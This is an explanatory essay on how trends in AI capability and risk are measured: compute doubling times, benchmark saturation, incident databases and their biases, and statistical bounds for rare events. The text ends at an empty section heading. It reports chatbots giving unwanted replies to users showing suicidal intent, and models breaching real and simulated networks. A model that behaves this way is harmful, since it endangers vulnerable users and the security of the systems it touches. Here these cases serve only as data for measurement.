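# Measuring the Trajectory of AI Capability and Risk, and Why the Data Have Been Scarce

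## What a trajectory of AI risk would have to measure

A trajectory of artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a series of comparable measurements of one quantity over time, from which an analyst can estimate how fast that quantity is changing. Epidemiologists have such series for many diseases, and aviation authorities have them for crashes. Most of the series for AI are short, new or missing. The systems at issue are mainly general-purpose models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and other data. They converse, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Legislators in several places have begun to regulate these companies, and to write good rules they need to know how large the dangers are today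 and how those dangers are changing.

A single measurement can show whether a system has already crossed a threshold, but not how long it will be before the next system does. Suppose today's best model scores 10 on a dangerous ability, regulators want a rule in force by the time the score reaches 100, and a rule takes two years to pass. From the same starting score, a model line that doubled its score every six months would reach 100 in about 20 months, before the rule was in force, while one that doubled its score every two years would take more than six and a half years.

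Repeated measurement also lets governments decide in advance when to reassess their plans. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the US research organisation RAND recommend that governments tie their plans to explicit triggers, observable readings that force a reassessment, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger works only if somebody keeps measuring, and they think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

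### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at Q₀ and grows at a continuous rate r, its value after a time t is

Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(rt)

The doubling time T is the value of t at which Q(t) = 2Q₀. That requires e^(rT) = 2, and taking natural logarithms gives rT = ln 2, so

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

Two readings Q₁ and Q₂, a time Δt apart, give r = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / Δt, and therefore

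T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

Some figures for insurers illustrate the formula. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on access to frontier models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, while publicly recorded incidents involving such models roughly doubled. Spending therefore doubled about every five months, and recorded incidents about every 24 months. The paper's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

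Any two rising readings yield a doubling time, whether or not the growth between them was exponential, so an analyst needs at least a third to check the shape of the curve. Measurement error also makes the doubling time uncertain. If readings of 100 and 200, taken a year apart, are each accurate to within 20%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.33 to 3, which puts the doubling time between about eight and 29 months. A constant proportional bias doesn't affect the result. An instrument that always captures a tenth of the true quantity gives the right doubling time, because the tenth cancels in Q₂/Q₁. But if the share captured rises from a tenth to a fifth between readings, the measured ratio is twice the true one, and the estimated doubling time is too short.

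### Six quantities, six units

"AI risk" is too loose a name for anything one could plot. At least six different quantities go under it, or feed into it.

| Quantity | What it is | A possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The resources that go into building a model | FLOP of training computation (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer), or dollars |
| Capability | What a system can do when testers set it up and prompt it to do its best | Time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time |
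| Propensity | How often a system behaves in a harmful or unwanted way in ordinary use | Unwanted replies per 1,000 conversations of a given kind |
| Safeguards | Measures that make harmful use or behaviour harder, such as a filter or a trained refusal | Hours a skilled tester needs to get past them |
| Exposure | How much people use a system, who they are and what they use it for | Conversations per month, or miles driven |
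| Incidents or harm | Events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and the damage | Events, deaths or dollars lost per year |

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse. A model may be able to write a convincing threat but almost never do so unless someone works hard to get one. Safeguards need their own row because a company can tighten or loosen a filter overnight without changing the model.

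Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses this definition, which comes from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. Public debate focuses heavily on capability, perhaps because tests produce scores that look like a trend, but those scores measure neither the probability nor the severity of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves. It describes models of cyberattacks in which AI can increase the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage done. A better score on a hacking test is mostly evidence about the chance that each step succeeds. It doesn't show how many people will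 attack or how defenders, who may have the same model, will respond.

Chatbots and self-harm make a good case, because the quantities moved in different directions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users came to them for support. They built the estimate mainly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT:

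- Weekly users worldwide rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
- About 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- Unwanted replies in OpenAI's tests made up roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones.

Extending these figures to all chatbots in the United States, they estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had unwanted replies, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did. The rate of unwanted replies fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of conversations with them rose by two thirds. The newer models were also more capable, but nobody could have inferred either change from their capability scores.

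The absolute numbers deserve little trust because OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, and the estimate applies their failure rate to every conversation on the subject. The falling rate is also calculated from OpenAI's own test results, and nobody counted the actual harm. Still, the case shows why a government that asks whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous has to say whether it means per conversation or in total.

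### What makes a series usable

To support an estimate of growth, a data series needs the same measurement method throughout, a known denominator, a stable detection rate, stated uncertainty, and coverage of unreleased models. AI data tend to fail several of these requirements at once.

The instruments wear out. A benchmark, the standard kind of test on which developers compare models, reaches saturation when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score yet reached, that the test no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish this from stagnation, in which the best models tie well below the ceiling and a new technique may yet separate them. Their index of saturation is

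S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. As the gap shrinks relative to SE, S approaches 1. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high or very high.

That count depends partly on how test size is measured. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The test counts as having 100 questions, so the standard error is about four percentage points and S is 0.78, or high saturation. If all 10,000 questions were counted, the standard error would be 0.4 points and S would be practically zero. Akhtar and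 colleagues found that the two methods rank benchmarks in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92) but place only 18% of them in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. Sarma and colleagues estimate that a leading benchmark often lasts less than two years. Analysts then have to switch tests, and the series breaks unless enough models have taken both the old test and the new one.

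Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with good public data on how much they are used. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents from a news-based database with those miles for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was flat, and the rate per million miles trended downward, though chance could easily have produced a decline of that size (p = 0.27).

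There is no public count of chatbot use, and the substitutes are rough. Trout and colleagues combined several series into an index of incidents and another of usage. Between 2023 and 2025 the first rose almost fourfold and the second about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by some 80%. The ratio still falls if any one of the underlying series is dropped, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 value, though there are only three annual points. The usage index also has problems. One component counts tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and newer models use far more of them on a single problem. Google's figures include the AI in ordinary web searches. If usage grows through tokens that had no chance of hurting anyone, the ratio falls without any gain in safety.

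Detection also changes over time. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let other people find users' shared chats, and deleted the links in bulk. These deletions would have accounted for more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, so Trout and colleagues excluded them. They also point out that a company that invests more in looking for violations will find more.

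News coverage is no steadier. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.12 between the monthly counts of self-driving collisions in a news-based record and in California's compulsory one. The two would track each other more closely if journalists reported a constant share of collisions. Noise explains part of the weak correlation, since the news-based record held only zero to four incidents a month, and counts that small vary by chance. Other harms hardly appear in incident records because they develop slowly and rarely produce an event anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists emotional dependency and subtle persuasion among them.

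Accounting for uncertainty can make a finding much weaker than the point estimates suggest, as it did in the self-harm case. Mengesha and colleagues allowed their harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then simulated the outcomes. Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell in 59% of the draws. In 32% the data supported no classification, and in 10% exposure and the rate of harm were both getting worse.

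Measuring unreleased models matters because companies use models internally, often before the public sees them. A series made only of released models reflects both what the technology can do and when companies choose to release it. If a company holds back its best system for six months, progress looks slower and then suddenly faster. The gap between what companies and the public can see is widest for the automation of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues regard as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid jumps in capability. They think companies are best placed to measure it but expect competition and fear of regulation to discourage them from sharing the results.

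### From harm to reported incident

Counts of incidents look like the most direct evidence of risk. Between a harm and an entry in a public record, however, stand several filters:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share detected × share reported

The share detected is the fraction of harms that somebody recognises as involving AI. The share reported is the fraction of those that reach a newspaper, a regulator or a database. Their product is the share of harms that become public. If people recognise 25% of harms and report 20% of those, 5% become public. If they recognise 50% and report 30% of those, 15% become public.

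Consider an invented product over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 6 | × 0.6 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,200 | × 1.2 |
| Share that becomes public | 5% | 15% | × 3 |
| Reports | 50 | 180 | × 3.6 |

In a year, reports rise by 260%, harms rise by 20%, and the rate of harm per use falls by 40%. Someone who treated reports as a count of harms would calculate that harms double every six and a half months, when they actually take nearly four years to double. The product has become safer to use but hurts more people than before, and a health service planning for the victims would care about the number of people hurt, not the rate.

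Worse, an alarming history could produce the same reports as this one. If the public share stays at 5% and the rate climbs from 10 to 18 harms per million uses, the second year brings 3,600 harms and again exactly 180 reports. With two report counts and four unknown factors for each year, no statistical method can recover the true history without outside information on at least some of those factors. Drug regulators have long had this problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* summarises guidance that advises against using such reports to estimate how frequent a side effect is.

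### Events too rare to count

For the gravest dangers, such as AI-aided biological attacks, even a perfect reporting system would have nothing to count for years, and the absence of events is weak evidence. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5% and solve:

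(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Surgeons know the result from *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which offers it as a reminder to those who boast of operations without complications. That paper recommends the approximation for n above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact form for smaller samples.

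If a chatbot passes a thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 failures over 100 million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Self-driving cars pose the same problem. Human drivers in America average about one death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to cover some 300 million miles without a death just to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concluded that test fleets could need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough.

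The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the investigators would have caught only a tenth of failures, the bound rises tenfold, to 30/n. With AI, the trials also change over time, since a company that replaces its model has, strictly speaking, started again from n = 0.

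For society-wide catastrophes, the natural trial is roughly a year. If we treat the four years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to late 2026 as four independent trials without a catastrophe, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. The bound is that high mostly because four years without a catastrophe can prove very little, so it should not be read as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such upper limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire, and that analysts do better to use everything else they know.

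So analysts turn to near misses and precursors, which happen more often. In a near miss, most of the conditions for serious harm are present, and only a late barrier or luck prevents it. A precursor is an earlier event in the same sequence, such as a dangerous request that gets past a filter. Nuclear engineers built a discipline on this idea, which Jackson and colleagues trace to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

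Testing each barrier separately can take far fewer trials than counting disasters. Suppose one use in 100,000 is a dangerous attempt, a filter misses one attempt in 100, and a second barrier misses one in 1,000. If the barriers fail independently, there will be one disaster in 10 billion uses. Establishing a bound that low by counting disasters would take 30 billion uses without one, while testers can measure each barrier directly by staging a few thousand attempts. But if half the attempts that get past the filter also get past the second barrier, the rate is one disaster in 20 million uses, which is 500 times worse, and separate tests of each barrier would never reveal this. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models of AI risk make this kind of independence assumption and that it is rarely justified, because the abilities useful at one step of an attack tend to improve together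 with those useful at the next.

The designers of a nuclear reactor can list most of the ways it might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. Estimates of AI risk also can't yet be checked against outcomes. Flood models can be tested against decades of flood records, but the AI catastrophes that Jackson and colleagues have in mind have not happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of measuring the risk. This is an acute form of what policy writers call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence, but the workshop paper describes them as poorly documented. Like harms, they must be detected and reported before anyone can count them, and there is less pressure to report them because a near miss leaves no victim to complain.

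## 2017 to 2022: the first series counted computing power and test scores

Until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most evidence about the pace of AI came from what researchers chose to publish. A typical paper reported which chips trained a system, how long they ran, and what the system scored on a standard test. Researchers gave these details so that others could reproduce the work, and because a record score got a paper noticed. They had no such reason to publish how many people used a system or whom it hurt. The first series therefore covered inputs and capability, using data that outsiders could collect without any company's help.

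### The AI Index

Yoav Shoham, a retired Stanford computer scientist, thought people discussing AI were "flying blind" and conceived the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, he recruited a steering committee from SRI International, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), separated the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from technical performance, such as how well computers recognised images or proved theorems.

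The index mainly compiled data from other sources, so each entry was only as reliable as its source, and the index had no single growth rate to report. The closest was an experimental "vibrancy" index, which combined academic and industrial trends to measure how active the field was. That measure could double without any AI system becoming more capable or more dangerous. The full index, now in its ninth edition, has nine chapters on topics ranging from research and development to public opinion. The chapter on test results, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), acknowledges that AI is improving faster than the tests can track.

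### Training computation

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI produced a series with a real growth rate by estimating how much arithmetic had gone into training prominent AI systems. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* explains that they chose this quantity because computing power is "unusually quantifiable", while better algorithms and data are hard to track. They also thought it was the measure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were.

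They had two ways of estimating an entry, and AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, illustrates both. One is to count the operations. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image, and each step is two operations. During training the computer also works backwards through the program to find out how each connection should change. That takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so the total is three times the cost of processing the image. AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times:

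1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other way starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip could perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that it achieved a third of that:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The agreement isn't always this close. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

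Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, training computation grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. It would have grown about sixfold at the pace OpenAI later estimated for 1959 to 2012, about two years per doubling. Even if the computation estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

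The choice of systems and dates mattered more. OpenAI based its trend on 15 systems, which it picked partly because they had used a lot of computation for their time. Carey (2018) soon warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. Growth did slow, at least among the systems that used the most computation. GPT-3, the language model that used the most in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI's trend implied several hundred times as much.

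Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the measurement with 123 systems dating back to 1952. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance through more than 1,000 citations. Models from 2020 onward were too new for those tests, so the researchers used their own judgement. They estimated computation much as OpenAI had, counted only the final training run, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the results. To check how much errors might matter, they refitted the lines 1,000 times on resampled data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2.

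Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Sevilla and colleagues separated a small group of exceptionally large models, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, which used far more compute than the others from the start but doubled more slowly, about every ten months. This distinction explains much of the disagreement with OpenAI, which used data from a short period that included the jump to the large models and treated the jump as part of one steady trend. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to all their models from roughly the same period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost OpenAI's figure. But they had picked out the large models by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match, and they said they weren't confident in the division.

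Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, took over the data set, and its *AI Models* now covers more than 3,500 systems. As of November 2026, the institute's *Trends in AI* reports that computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Data on AI Models* gave a growth rate of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds, with most of the growth coming from higher spending rather than better chips.

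| Analysis | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, in roughly OpenAI's window | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All but the exceptionally large | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Exceptionally large only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2025 | About 6 months |
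| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

This is probably the best long series in the field, but its recent entries are weaker than its old ones. For a typical language model, the operation count reduces to a short formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the 6 is the same 2 × 3 used for AlexNet. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could do this calculation because OpenAI had published both numbers.

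Companies later stopped giving such details for many of their leading models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a way to estimate the missing computation from a model's test scores, using the relationship between scores and computation in models where both are known. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how computation affects scores, since they already assume that relationship. It labels its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports, which means that the true figure probably lies within a factor of about 30 either way. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 30 is just over two years of progress. Errors of that size do not obscure a trend that has run for more than a decade, but they may make it impossible to tell whether growth slowed last year.

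Computation is also an input, and the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero matched the play of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the computation. A series that tracks training computation would show this as a decline. In translation, a new design outperformed one from three years earlier with 61 times less computation. So even a perfect record of training computation would not show how fast capability was growing.

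### Test scores and why they broke

Researchers measured capability with benchmarks. The best known was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. The usual measure was the error rate, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning program's error rate was about 26% in 2011, 16% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and under 4% in 2015. A person who had practised the same task had an error rate of about 5%. In the last contest the winner's error rate was 2.3%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

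Language tests became too easy more quickly. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in April 2018, when the best system scored about 70 out of 100. By mid-2019, the best systems had passed the human score of 87. Its designers had already released a harder set, SuperGLUE, on which people scored 89.8 and the best system at launch scored 71.5. In January 2021, a system beat the human score with 90.3.

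Nobody could join these records into one series. BERT, Google's language model of 2018, scored about 80 on GLUE but 69 on SuperGLUE because SuperGLUE's questions were harder. Later capability indices linked tests by using models with scores on more than one.

Percentage scores are also capped at 100%, so a score of 60% can't double and a doubling time makes no sense for it. A two-point gain may also be much easier near the bottom of the scale than near the top. Training computation has a true zero and no ceiling, which is partly why there were growth rates for computation but not for test scores.

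Progress on one test was also a poor guide to progress on the next. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at the scores in 2013 might have predicted speech recognition in 2015, but not that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018 language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension while remaining useless for most work. Tests have saturated at least as fast since then. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* cites a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix faults in real software.

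### A proposal that governments do the measuring

Companies, universities and nonprofits did all of this measurement. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark argued that governments should take such measurements themselves, continuously, as they do with inflation. Clark, who had sat on the AI Index's first steering committee, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

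Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test systems already on the market, follow progress and attention in research, and judge how mature AI was in fields that mattered to policy, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack. For testing, their example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied more than a hundred systems and found large demographic differences in performance. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously so that officials could see whether the differences were shrinking.

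For research, they would have used the same public papers, benchmark scores and estimates of training computation as everyone else. The AI Index already showed, for example, that computer vision accounted for 31.7% of the AI papers posted to a major preprint server in 2020. They also suggested pilot projects to collect information that papers don't contain, including a national record of harms and counts of AI systems in use in each sector.

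Governments would set the questions and keep the core data, while universities and firms could do some of the technical work. A modest version would need only a few people in an existing agency, while an ambitious one would need a new department. The main worry was that a measurement office's results would never reach the officials making decisions, so each pilot would start from a need that some part of government already had.

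They did not ask for special access to companies' internal information, and in hindsight that omission is more telling than what they did ask for. Governments would see roughly what an ordinary customer could see, though the plan allowed for some confidential sharing on security threats. The plan was therefore easy to start. In 2021, when developers still published a good deal, it would have captured much of what mattered, but it could not have covered models that companies kept to themselves.

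They predicted that without such monitoring, the gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried laws, and industry would pay for measurements that suited its interests.

Parts of the plan came about later. In November 2023, for instance, Britain founded a state institute to test advanced models, though it is unclear whether the proposal influenced that decision. Five years after the proposal, *The Closing Window* (2026) was still urging governments to track AI capabilities, and its proposals went further than Whittlestone and Clark's. It recommends legally requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with protection for employees who speak out.

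### What the early series left out

Together, the AI Index, the computation estimates and the benchmarks gave a fair picture of inputs but a fragmented one of capability. They contained almost nothing on propensity. Gender Shades and the NIST study came closer because they examined which people commercial products failed, but neither was a regular series. Research papers seldom described safeguards because their purpose was to show what a system could do, not how hard it was to misuse. Data on exposure were mostly private business information, and the first public databases of AI incidents had only just begun.

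These omissions may have mattered little for a language model that only a few laboratories used, but they mattered more for facial recognition, which companies such as Clearview AI were already selling. The published figures showed how quickly image recognition was improving and roughly how much computation it took, but not how many faces the police had searched, what stopped an officer from looking up a neighbour, or how many people had been arrested because of a false match.

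## Since 2020: databases of AI incidents and what their counts show

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 as a public collection of cases in which AI systems had harmed someone or nearly done so. Three later collections are also useful for studying trends. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity. RiskNet, which researchers in Beijing described in 2026, is by far the largest. All four rely mainly on news reports.

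### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. Their guide defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so a lawsuit can qualify before any court has ruled on it. Mengesha and colleagues compared the main databases before building their self-harm estimate, and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

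The OECD's monitor draws its entries from news articles and doesn't need contributors. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. An incident must have led to harm, directly or indirectly, while a hazard need only plausibly lead to it, which is a low bar. On 1 December 2026, the hazards listed in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

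*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) began with about 683 million items, nearly all English-language news articles, and added about three million negative stories about AI from a commercial Chinese supplier. A language model kept an article as an incident report only if the article identified a main actor, an AI system, a type of event, and a time or place. About a third of the 777,100 articles that dealt with AI risks passed. The rest were mostly commentary and general discussion.

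### One event or several

If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, an editor could record one incident or 1,000. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, found that some patterns of incident create ambiguities that editors cannot fully remove. The database's editors group articles by hand and sometimes put several closely related events under one incident number.

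The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar summaries on file, and a language model decides whether any of them describe the same event. But the software collects articles about an event for only four days. It is likely to record later articles as separate incidents, so it can count a story repeatedly if it stays in the news for months. The monitor's list for 1 December had one entry on an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks. Another entry combined what looks like the same breach with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain. The monitor labelled both entries incidents.

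For RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two reports described the same event. They first merged reports in chains, so that if report A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. Small errors then spread until a single "incident" contained more than 260,000 reports. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which produced 54,386 incidents. On a test set of 351 known incidents, this stricter rule produced 476 groups, or 36% too many.

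### How the databases grade severity

The AI Incident Database leaves grading incidents to separate classification schemes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker applies one of them with a language model. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each kind of harm from that list, without the original articles, whose commentary had led to mistakes. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

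Humans don't agree very well either. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents in ten categories of harm. The measure of their agreement was

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

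The OECD uses a language model to assign each event a severity based on three articles about it. RiskNet labels incidents with the four risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, which depend more on what a system is used for than on how much damage it did. The model that labelled the full collection chose the correct level in 54% of test cases.

Grades this unreliable make it hard to tell whether incidents are becoming more serious. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports fewer "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content over the past seven years, but that may be because editors and journalists lost interest in trivial cases as serious ones became easier to find.

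### The yearly counts

| Collection | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Each year before 2022 | Under 100 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 incidents |
| OECD monitor | January 2026, a record at the time | 435 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Total on 1 December 2026 | About 19,533 incidents and hazards |
| RiskNet | 2016–2025 | 54,386 incidents |

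The yearly figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They imply growth of 55% in 2025, or a doubling time of about 19 months. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, gives a similar rate of 50% a year for 2022 to 2024. The OECD's running total for its monitor also rose by about 600 entries in the three weeks before 1 December 2026, or 28 a day.

None of these series is final, because editors keep adding old events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 37 of them concern events in 2025, a tenth of the total Stanford HAI had published for that year. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed some manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters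 as measuring how often harm occurs.

The OECD's series also has a break in November 2024. Until then the monitor used older machine-learning techniques, and OECD's *Event Registry data* describes software that scored the tone of an article's first five sentences. The OECD is relabelling older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, a rise across that date partly reflects the switch. RiskNet has a similar problem because two thirds of its incident reports come from the Chinese supplier, whose data begin in October 2023. A yearly count would jump at that point even if incidents had not become more frequent.

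### Wider use, more press or more harm

The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it harms them and what share of the harm becomes public. Growth in use could account for the whole rise in reports. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled between January and December 2025, while the yearly count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%. If all AI use had grown as fast as ChatGPT's and the same share of harms had become public, harm per user would have fallen. This comparison is rough because many incidents involve cars, cameras or image generators rather than chatbots.

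Press attention could also account for the whole rise. According to the OECD's monitor, the number of incidents has grown, but more slowly than AI news as a whole. More reporters covering AI will find more incidents, and this probably affects whether the least-reported ones are counted. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents rest on a single report, and each would be missing if one journalist had written about something else. But newspapers write more about AI partly because more people use it, so dividing the count by both usage and press coverage would correct for some of the growth in usage twice.

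The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) handles the growth in coverage by sorting reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracking each theme's share. The shares show which subjects are gaining attention relative to others, but not whether harm is growing, because they would stay the same if the harm in every theme doubled.

Easier submission probably matters less, because the OECD's count doesn't depend on submissions and has also risen sharply. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database now use keyword alerts, machine translation and language models to find cases, but nobody has measured how many entries this adds.

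A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not rely on press reports. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that AI incidents became more frequent at a small group of companies but did not spread to others. However, managers would not know about most scams or harms to private users.

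Some of the rise is almost certainly real. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp increase since 2022. Convincing voice cloning was not widely available before then, so journalists can't have missed thousands of voice-cloning frauds in 2019. The counts are good evidence that new kinds of harm have appeared, but they don't reliably show how fast the total is growing.

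### Counts as a lower bound

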